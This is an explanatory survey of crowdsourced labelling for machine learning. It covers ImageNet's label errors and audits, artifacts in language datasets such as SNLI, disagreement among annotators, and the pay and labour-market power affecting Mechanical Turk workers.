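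AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that slides small filters across a picture to detect simple patterns, such as edges, and combines these into larger shapes in later layers. The network learns its filters from the labelled examples. Most earlier systems used features that researchers had designed by hand, and learned only how to classify photographs from those features. By 2014 all the leading entrants relied heavily on convolutional networks.

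### Labels, processors and network design

Every team in the main competition of 2012 could train on the same labelled photographs, so AlexNet won because of its design and computing power rather than better labels. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network, which had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. These chips were developed for video games, but they suit training because they perform many simple calculations at once. The team also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to make it less likely to memorise the examples.

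Network design and computing power also explain most of the later progress. The competition's dataset did not change between 2012 and 2014, yet the winning error rate fell from 16.4 to 6.7 per cent.

The argument for crediting the labels is that these networks could not have learned so much without them. Neural networks had read handwritten numbers on cheques since the 1980s, but had not worked well on varied photographs. A network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise a small dataset without learning anything that works on new pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of training data, together with efficient software and graphics processors.

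There is also some evidence that checking the photographs by hand helped. Deng and colleagues tested a simple recognition method on 16 kinds of animal, and it did better with photographs that workers had approved than with unchecked search results. But this was a small test of an older method, and it doesn't show how AlexNet would have done with unchecked data.

Adding labels to an already large collection helped less. AlexNet's error fell by 1.1 percentage points with the extra ImageNet photographs, and part of that fall came from averaging the answers of more networks. Li and Deng also quote a 2017 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that performance rose by about the same amount each time the training data grew tenfold.

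AlexNet needed labels, graphics processors and a good network design, so the credit can't be divided into percentages. The labels made training a large network possible, the processors made it practical, and the design accounts for much of AlexNet's lead over teams with the same data. The labels also made the result convincing, because every team was scored on the same hidden test. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for the new networks, but not as their cause.

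By 2015 the winning network had a lower error rate than the usual human figure of 5.1 per cent, which comes from a trial by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. According to Li and Deng, some human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds, and some from not knowing that a category existed. The comparison shows that the network had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories better than one practised person had, but not that it could see better than people in general.

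### What the labels got wrong

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, traced many errors to the yes-or-no checks. A worker deciding whether a feather boa is a quill may say yes because nobody has offered "feather boa" as an alternative. Another problem is that each photograph has only one label. If it shows a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, the label depends on which search found the photograph. A few pairs of categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", mean practically the same thing.

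Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers commonly use to compare models. Six models suggested labels. Where all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it without further checks, so they would have missed any mistake that the models and the original label shared. For the remaining 24,889 photographs, five crowdworkers judged each suggested label, seeing up to eight suggestions at a time, and the team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and none for the other 3,163.

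The new labels showed that some recent progress was less general than it had seemed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels went with an extra 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The best models' predictions also matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

Part of the explanation is that models had learned to predict which of several correct labels an image had been given in ImageNet. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own categories. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time, but two leading models matched it 71 per cent of the time.

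A second audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used a model to find 5,440 suspicious labels in the same validation set. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, where the original labels had also come from, looked at each photograph and chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted 2,916 errors, or 5.83 per cent of the set.

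That total includes 597 photographs for which most workers said that both labels applied, so the original label was only incomplete, and another 598 for which there was no majority. Most workers rejected the original label for the remaining 1,721, or 3.4 per cent of the set. Nobody checked the labels that the model had not flagged, so the audit probably missed some errors.

Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models, but larger networks reproduced the labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones did. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled photographs became just 6 per cent more prevalent, a network with 18 layers would outperform a similar one with 50 layers on the corrected labels. Companies often have noisier data than ImageNet, so they could choose the wrong model by trusting their test labels.

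The most thorough audit found more errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators go through the whole validation set. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the photographs needed more than one label. They counted 1,886 photographs that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and another 4,150 that showed something from the list but had the wrong label. One photograph labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake.

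Even this careful project had trouble deciding what counted as a correct label. At first the annotators tried to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked. The team switched to labelling objects people notice immediately, and kept revising the category definitions as new problems appeared.

### A new test set with the same recipe

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by collecting new photographs and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models trained on ImageNet were about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. The stable ranking suggested that researchers had not simply tuned their models to the old test photographs.

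The size of the drop depended heavily on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who selected a photograph as belonging to a category. Recht and colleagues tried to match the original set's frequencies in one new test set. On another, made up of the photographs that workers selected most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. Both new sets came from the same pool of candidates, so requiring more agreement among workers could turn a large drop into a small gain.

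Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching was flawed. With only about ten workers per photograph, the measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. Suppose 90 per cent of workers would select a clear photograph and 50 per cent would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the original photographs are clear, but only 40 per cent of the new candidates are.

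If seven of ten workers select an original photograph and seven of ten select a new one, the new one's result is more likely to be inflated by chance. If the researchers asked many more workers, about 76 per cent on average would select the original photograph and 60 per cent the new one. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

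### Categories for people

The full ImageNet included many of WordNet's insults and moral judgements as categories of people. In *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen listed examples such as "kleptomaniac", "loser" and "bad person". They also released ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves and see which of these labels a model gave them.

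The yes-or-no procedure could not filter out such categories because it tested whether workers agreed on an answer, not whether the question could be answered from a photograph. Several workers could agree to call a stranger a kleptomaniac even though the photograph contained no evidence of theft.

ImageNet's team reviewed the dataset's person categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), by Yang, Qinami and colleagues. Of 2,832 categories, they judged 1,593 unsafe, either because the words were offensive or because they classified people by something sensitive, such as sexual orientation. Removing these categories eliminated about 600,000 photographs. The team then asked crowdworkers how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought an image to mind. Only 158 passed, since a photograph can't show, for example, whether someone is a philanthropist.

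These removals had little effect on the competition's 1,000 categories, because only three of those categories described people: "scuba diver", "groom" and "baseball player". Most researchers use that subset, which means many papers about ImageNet never involved the offensive labels.

### ImageNet's role now

The competition ended in 2017, but researchers still use its data. Volkov and colleagues describe accuracy on the validation set as the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, and most papers still use the original labels from 2012. Developers also commonly train a network on ImageNet first and then adapt it to a different task, for which they may have far fewer labels. In 2022 Li and Krishna wrote that almost every computer vision method used models pretrained this way.

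ImageNet now does little to separate the best specialised models. The description of the 2021 NeurIPS workshop *ImageNet* already said that models were close to "solving" it. The top model in the 2026 audit, EVA-02, scored 91.3 per cent on the original labels and 91.4 per cent on the corrected ones, with a single guess per photograph. The score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. Correcting the labels thus narrowed the gap between the two models, which suggests that the original labels gave an advantage to models trained on ImageNet.

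ImageNet's labelling problems also affect newer tests that reuse its categories or methods. Volkov and colleagues estimated that six of these tests have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's, measured by the same method. They also concluded that a language model working alone now labels images better than crowdworkers who lack substantial training, and that trained people working with a model do better still. When their annotators reviewed difficult photographs for which GPT-4o's label differed from theirs, they accepted its label or added it to their own about half the time.

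## What crowd-written language data taught models, 2015 to 2024

ImageNet's workers answered yes-or-no questions about existing photographs. Language researchers often needed new text, such as a question about a paragraph, so they paid crowdworkers to write it. Voting can remove wrong answers, but it can't reveal that thousands of correct sentences share patterns of wording that make their labels predictable.

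### Writing sentences and questions to order

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, tests whether a program can tell how two sentences relate. The second sentence may follow from the first (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk supplied its 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as in any earlier corpus of its type (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*).

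Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Workers therefore supplied a label with each sentence they wrote. The single example in the instructions paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

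Captions let workers assume that both sentences described the same scene, which solved an older problem in judging contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat.

Four more workers then labelled each of 56,951 pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98 per cent of these pairs, and all five matched for 58 per cent. The team admitted only workers with high approval rates but still found some who guessed at random, and eventually restricted the task to about 30 trusted workers. Bowman and colleagues did not state the pay when they described the collection.

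Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *SQuAD*) paid workers $9 an hour to create the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Workers spent about four minutes on each Wikipedia paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the shortest piece of text that answered each one. They needed an approval rate of 97 per cent, at least 1,000 completed HITs and a location in the United States or Canada. They were asked to use their own words, and the task page blocked copying and pasting. They wrote 107,785 questions on 536 articles. At the recommended speed, covering all 23,215 paragraphs would take about 1,550 hours and cost $13,900 in pay, or 13 cents a question.

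Programs improved quickly on SQuAD. On a 100-point measure of how far an answer's words overlap with the accepted answer, the SQuAD team's best program scored 51.0 and people scored 86.8. Before the end of 2016, *NewsQA* (2016) cited a model that scored 77.8. *Question Answering Survey* (2021) describes a second version of the dataset, which added 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraph, so a program that always picks a phrase from it gets all of them wrong.

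### Guessing the label from half the pair

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, so it could not check whether that sentence followed from the first. It still predicted 67.0 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset built in a similar way from nine sources of text, it got about 53 per cent right, compared with 35 per cent for guessing.

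The classifier could do this because workers had used similar shortcuts. "Nobody" was a strong sign of contradiction. So was "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" was another, probably because so many of the original captions were about dogs.

To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues compared how often a word and a label occurred together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

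log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

With three equally common labels, a word that appears only in contradictions has a ratio of 3 inside the brackets, the highest possible. But each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appeared in at most 3.2 per cent of the contradicting sentences, so the classifier had to combine many small clues. Length was one of them, since neutral sentences tended to be longer. Some workers had also written true sentences by deleting words from the caption.

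Several of the clues also appear in the example about the two dogs. Its true caption replaces "dogs" with "animals", mentions the outdoors and drops the number. Its neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purposes were typical of neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably influenced the workers. But replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to write a true sentence, and many workers might have done it without the example.

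They then retested three leading models on the SNLI test pairs, split into those the one-sentence classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard").

| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The gap suggests that all three models relied heavily on the clues. They had also learned something else, because they still got about 70 per cent of the hard pairs right, even though the clues in those pairs point to the wrong label.

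Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. If a researcher removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Collecting more votes would not help either, because the individual labels are correct and the problem is in the collection as a whole. Other inference datasets had similar faults. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), an earlier study found that models using only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets.

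### Recognising individual annotators

A few prolific workers often write most of a dataset, so a model may learn their writing habits as well as the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three datasets, in part by giving a model the identity of each example's writer.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without the writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
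|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough that it may have been due to chance. In a second test, the model had to identify, from the text alone, which of a dataset's five most prolific annotators, if any, had written an example. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for those in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 for MultiNLI.

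The third test used examples by people whose writing the model had not been trained on. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points for all five groups of new writers, although each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

A model might score lower on new writers' examples because those examples are harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved up to 30 per cent of a prolific annotator's examples from the test set to the training data. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so the model had needed to learn the person's style. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among annotators. Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

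The study by Geva and colleagues also exposed a gap in research ethics rules. Kaushik, Lipton and London point out in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that the study analysed the workers themselves, using anonymous identifiers that other researchers had published. If the researchers who collected the data had done the same analysis, US rules would have required an ethics review, but it is unclear whether the rules required one for Geva and colleagues.

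### Patterns from the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets with what workers then wrote. On average, 73 per cent of the examples for a dataset shared one pattern of words, and about 61 per cent of the collected data had the same pattern. One task asked for questions about how long events last. All three of its examples used "how long", and so did 87.6 per cent of the workers' questions.

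"How long" is also the natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues had ten people write questions with and without the examples. The phrase appeared in 68 per cent of the duration questions written with examples and 38 per cent of those written without. In another task, "What is the name" fell from 32 to 8 per cent when the examples were removed. The examples seem to have had an effect, though the test was small and "How long" was already common without them.

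The patterns mattered most when a model trained only on examples that contained them. On DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, a model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. When it trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. On the six datasets where Parmar and colleagues tested two sizes of the same model with the full training data, the smaller model scored about 5 points higher on questions with the pattern than on the rest, and the larger one scored 1.5 points higher.

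The models in these experiments are all small by the standards of 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. But the clues are still in the test data, and researchers have kept using it. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluated large language models on both SNLI and MultiNLI.

### Disagreement that more votes don't settle

In more than two-fifths of the pairs the SNLI team checked, at least one of the five labels differed from the rest. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that researchers were wrong to treat such disagreement as a fault. They had asked workers which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who used gadolinium agents showed signs of a disease. Some workers chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and most experts could not say which the sentence meant.

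An alternative called crowd truth keeps the votes for every possible answer. One sentence received 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else. Another received four for "causes", three for "associated with" and four for "other", which suggests that its meaning is unclear.

To check a worker, the method compares that person's votes with everyone else's. It treats each set of votes as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if the votes have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For someone who chose "causes" for the second sentence, the other votes are 3, 3 and 4, so the score is

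3 / √(3² + 3² + 4²) = 0.51.

A lone vote for "treats" would score 0. The method averages a worker's scores over many sentences and leaves out the least clear ones, so that workers aren't penalised for being given a batch of unclear sentences.

Aroyo and Welty also claimed that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative", which their evidence does not show. One of their example sentences states that people fought the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were in short supply. Readers may disagree about whether that sentence means antibiotics treat typhus, but whether they do is a medical question with an answer. Their method also treats some answers as mistakes, since it marks as low quality any workers who persistently disagree with everyone else.

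Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement would disappear with more answers. They had 50 workers judge each of about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, including SNLI, and paid 30 cents for every 20 pairs. Workers used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true. If workers differed only through carelessness or chance, their answers for each pair should cluster around one value.

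For each pair, the researchers fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several to most of the answers, then checked which better predicted ten held-back answers. In 20 per cent of pairs, the mixture had a substantial second cluster. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the usual practice of combining votes suited them.

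Workers disagreed more when they had more context. The average variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, so carelessness may explain some of the increase.

Annotators' answers to some questions depend on their beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these scores accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. More conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

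Race made less difference. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59. A requester who recruited a racially mixed group could therefore still get a narrow range of beliefs. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, rated anti-Black posts more like annotators who held more racist beliefs. Similar disagreements arose later over which of two chatbot answers was better.

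### Judging a fact and judging a violation

The wording of a question can change the answers even when the annotators come from the same platform. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. They collected 2,000 photographs or texts for each set. Twenty workers per item said whether each of three features was present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any of the three. Another twenty saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

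The two methods should give the same result, but the questions about features produced more violations. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

Combining three answers could explain part of the difference. If someone wrongly says yes to each feature 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the three answers will be wrong 14 per cent of the time. But workers judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Telling the first group what the features were for, without showing them the rule, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a yes could harm someone.

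The two groups differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of individual meals but only 3.5 per cent of comments. A test at the 5 per cent level could produce as many differences as were found for comments by chance, so the evidence that the groups differed on any particular comment is weak.

Models trained on answers about features also found violations where workers who had seen the rule did not. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels had been corrupted. A developer who wants software to enforce a rule should therefore ask annotators whether an item breaks it. All the workers came from Mechanical Turk, so other groups might judge differently.

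### When there is a right answer

Many tasks have right answers, and keeping every worker's answer to them would preserve the mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 SQuAD questions and found that only 6.1 per cent lacked a unique answer or had a recorded answer they disputed. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) dealt with phrases such as "began the book", where the reader must supply the missing activity. Workers disagreed, but usually only one label was correct, and the difficulty was in imagining a different situation.

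Clearer rules work best when the requester has the authority to decide what a label means, as a website does with its own policy on comments. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines made annotators agree more without improving the labels. One set of guidelines, which took more than a year to write, told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from" the chaos in the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital.

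Expert annotators help with some questions, but they also disagree. The medical experts in Aroyo and Welty's work agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of sentences. Their average accuracy across 12 relations was 79 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the crowd. The crowd's lead depends on one vague relation, "associated with", on which the experts scored 31 per cent and the crowd 87. Without it, the experts would lead by 84 to 80. Some expert errors came from using medical knowledge that wasn't in the sentence, such as marking one disease as the cause of another because they knew it was.

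Pavlick and Kwiatkowski preferred to keep the whole distribution of answers and test whether models could predict it. This costs more. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the pattern of answers settled. At two cents an answer, labelling 10,000 sentences with 15 workers each would cost $3,000 before fees, compared with $600 with three workers each. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguous items, which might let a requester buy extra answers only for those. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) also looks at predicting where people will differ.

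A distribution of labels still describes only the people who answered, and someone has to decide what to do with it. If 40 per cent of annotators call a comment abusive, a moderator must either remove it or leave it up. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argued that forcing annotators into one answer erases minority views. But they also needed a single decision on whether to include each paper, so they required two of three reviewers to agree and settled disputes by discussion.

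Munir and colleagues also note that annotators increasingly check labels suggested by a model, and are more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. This makes high agreement between annotators harder to interpret. The same doubt applies to the Penn Treebank's corrected tags, where annotators may have agreed because the tags were right or because they had left the same mistakes uncorrected.

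## What the workers earned and how they organised, 2008 to 2026

Requesters knew the people who labelled ImageNet and wrote SNLI's sentences only by alphanumeric IDs, and Amazon published nothing about how the workforce was changing. Researchers learned about the workers mainly by posting surveys on Mechanical Turk as paid tasks.

### Who did the work

At first most workers were American. Amazon paid cash only to people with a US bank account and gave everyone else gift cards, which discouraged workers abroad. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross and colleagues, 2010) described a shift from Americans with moderate incomes towards a more international group, including many young, well-educated Indians, and suggested that some people now treated the work as a full-time job. Surveys cited in *Turkopticon* (Irani and Silberman, 2013) put the American share at 46.8 per cent.

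Amazon restricted enrolment from abroad in 2012, and Americans later made up a clear majority again. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people, of whom 75 per cent were in the United States and 16 per cent in India. The true Indian share was lower, because Indian workers were more likely to take the survey.

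Women made up 51 per cent of respondents overall and 55 per cent of those in the United States. About 60 per cent of the workers were born after 1980, compared with 40 per cent of working-age Americans. The median household income of American workers was around $47,000, about $10,000 below the national median. Americans were about 45 per cent of the workers at 10:00 UTC and 90 per cent at midnight, so a requester could get a different group of annotators by posting a batch at another hour.

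Many workers had more education than the tasks required. Irani (2026), in *Algorithms of Suspicion*, cites a 2016 study by the International Labour Organization in which 45.2 per cent of American workers and 90.7 per cent of Indian workers had a college or postgraduate degree.

### Registered accounts and people at work

In 2017 Amazon was still advertising access to more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries. Difallah and colleagues estimated that at least 100,000 were available for work and that only about 2,000 were active at any moment. Half of any group of workers left within 12 to 18 months, but new arrivals kept the total fairly stable.

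Their method came from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second group. If n₁ workers answer a survey in one month, n₂ answer in another and m answer both times, the simplest estimate of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If 1,000 people answer each month and 100 of them answer in both months, N is 10,000. But the formula assumes everyone is equally likely to answer. Suppose there are 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 have a 50 per cent chance of answering in any month and 9,000 have a 1 per cent chance. About 590 people would answer each month, and about 251 would answer in both months, almost all of them from the more active group. The formula would then give a total of about 1,390 workers.

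Difallah and colleagues allowed for these differences and think an earlier estimate of 7,300 workers was far too low because it did not account for them. Other counts use different measures. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016), cite estimates of 50,000 active workers and of 1,000 to 10,000 "full-time equivalents". A 2020 study that Irani mentions counted 30,000 people active in a given month.

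### What an hour of work paid

The most detailed record of earnings comes from a browser extension that workers installed to see how much tasks paid per hour. It also logged when they accepted, submitted or returned each task. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used its logs from September 2014 to January 2017, which covered 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers for 20,286 requesters. They removed the shortest and longest 5 per cent of task times, which scripts or forgotten browser windows could explain.

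The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and the mean was $3.13. Only 111 workers, or 4.2 per cent, averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Half of them had done 12 tasks or fewer, so some of the high averages reflect very little work. The minimum wage is only a benchmark here, because Amazon's terms classed the workers as independent contractors, whom the law does not cover.

These figures add up the time between accepting and submitting every task. They include tasks that workers returned unfinished, which earned nothing. They leave out the time spent looking for the next task, and they count some minutes twice, because 61 per cent of workers sometimes held several tasks at once. Holding tasks was a common way to stop other workers from taking them.

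Hara and colleagues therefore made two more estimates. One merged overlapping tasks into a single stretch of work. The other also counted any gap of less than a minute between tasks. Suppose a worker accepts two ten-cent tasks together, spends a minute on each, takes 40 seconds to find a third and spends a minute on that one. The worker's hourly pay depends on the method:

| How time is counted | Pay in the example | Median worker | Mean worker | Median per unit of work | Mean per unit of work |
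|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task's time added up | $4.50 | $1.77 | $3.13 | $2.54 | $5.66 |
| Overlapping tasks merged | $6.00 | $2.11 | $3.48 | $3.18 | $6.19 |
| Overlaps merged, short gaps included | $4.91 | $1.99 | $3.32 | $1.77 | $4.80 |

The last two columns give the rate for each task, or for each merged stretch of work, regardless of who did it. A few workers did many of the better-paid tasks, so these averages are higher than the averages per worker.

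Hara and colleagues write that ignoring unpaid work would raise the median to $3.18 and the mean to $6.19. But those figures, from the middle row, are per stretch of work, so part of the increase comes from no longer averaging by worker. For the median worker, counting the short gaps lowers pay by only 12 cents, from $2.11 to $1.99. Searching probably lowered pay by more than that, since none of the three methods counts a search that lasted more than a minute. The effect of rejected work on pay is also uncertain, because the extension recorded the requester's decision for only 29.6 per cent of tasks.

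The workers had chosen to install the extension, so they may not have been typical. Half of them logged about six hours or less, and beginners can lose a lot of time. Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia who later became an organiser, estimated that she had wasted two or three days on transcription tasks that looked well paid but took too long. But inexperience doesn't seem to explain the low figures. The average worker in the logs earned $95.96 in 54 hours, or about $1.78 an hour across all the recorded work, including that of the heaviest users. Overlapping tasks inflate those hours somewhat.

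### Where higher figures come from

In the same logs, the average requester paid much more, $11.58 an hour. This figure is higher because it counts each requester once, however much work they post, and Hara and colleagues found that low-paying requesters on Mechanical Turk posted far more tasks. Suppose nine requesters each post one hour of work at $12 an hour, and a tenth posts 91 hours at $2. The average requester pays $11 an hour, although the average pay for an hour of work is $2.90.

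Another higher figure comes from *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures*, by CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit participants. The average payment per HIT in its data rose from about $1.05 in 2016 and 2017 to $1.44 in 2020. Hourly pay depends on how long each task takes, so a $1.44 HIT pays $8.64 an hour if it takes ten minutes and $2.88 if it takes half an hour.

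The workers in Hara's logs earned an average of about seven cents a task, so the two sources describe different kinds of work. A worker who could fill the day with academic surveys might have earned several times the median, but most HITs paid less than 50 cents. In earlier studies, workers typically reported earning $1 to $6 an hour, which fits the logs. The logs end in January 2017, so they can't show whether hourly pay rose along with CloudResearch's prices.

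Comparing every worker's pay with the American minimum wage also hides differences in living costs. *Worker demographics and earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Milland and colleagues, 2019) later combined work logs with a survey to study pay gaps between groups, such as workers in different countries.

### How much power requesters had over pay

Low pay might mean that the labels were not worth much, or that requesters could pay less than the work was worth without losing many workers, a form of market power that economists call monopsony. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) tested for this power by measuring the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in the number of willing workers when a requester raises pay by 1 per cent. In a highly competitive market this elasticity would be large, because a requester who paid slightly less than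 others would lose almost all of its workers.

The researchers first used records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to see how quickly workers finished each batch. Better-paid tasks may also be longer or duller, so a simple comparison of pay and speed would be misleading. They instead trained one model to predict a batch's pay from its wording, size and other features, and another to predict how long it would stay on the site. Batches that paid more than predicted disappeared only slightly sooner than predicted, with an elasticity of about 0.08.

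Experiments gave similar results. In one, other researchers posted a simple task and asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided 1,800 of those who said yes into three groups and offered each group the same task at a different price, which the other groups could not see. Of the 600 workers in each group, 357 accepted at three cents, 351 at four cents and 371 at five cents, so raising the price by two-thirds brought in only 14 more people.

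In another experiment, workers had to think of uses for a brick. Of those offered nothing, 52 per cent accepted, compared with 58 per cent of those offered five cents and 69 per cent of those offered 25 cents. Pooling three such experiments gave an elasticity of 0.06. In two further experiments, people who had already started were asked whether they would continue for a bonus, and the elasticities were between about 0.05 and 0.24. The average across all five was 0.14.

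The next step is to work out what a requester would pay if it used this power fully. Suppose a label is worth p to the requester, who pays w for it, and the number of labels supplied is proportional to w raised to the power η, the elasticity. The requester's gain is proportional to (p − w)w^η. It is largest when

w = p × η / (1 + η).

With an elasticity of 0.1, the most profitable wage is 9 per cent of the label's value. Dube and colleagues add two elasticities, one for the initial price and one for the bonus. If these are 0.06 and 0.14, the wage is 17 per cent of the label's value, consistent with their conclusion that workers would receive less than 20 per cent of what they produce.

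That last figure was calculated, because nobody measured what the labels were worth to requesters. The calculation assumes that requesters push pay as low as is profitable, but some may pay more because they want fast results or think it fair. The people in the first set of experiments had also asked for more work beforehand, so they may have been less particular about pay. The evidence that workers respond weakly to pay is stronger, because records of real batches and randomised offers both show it.

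Dube and colleagues think requesters' power over pay came mainly from differences in which tasks people liked and from the difficulty of comparing tasks, which workers could sort by price but not by hourly pay. It did not come from a shortage of requesters, although 10 per cent of them posted 98 per cent of the tasks. Silberman and Irani add that workers often stayed with a requester that had cut its prices, because finding another reliable one took unpaid time.

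### The case for the platform

Defenders of Mechanical Turk point out that nobody had to use it. Workers chose their own hours, could stop whenever they liked, and sometimes had no better way to earn money. The International Labour Organization found people who fitted the work around caring for children or elderly relatives, and others with disabilities who earned a living from it. Irani and Silberman, who began as strong critics, wrote that for every worker who needed the money for rent or groceries they found another who worked for fun or to "kill time". Two dollars an hour may be reasonable pay for someone who would otherwise be watching television.

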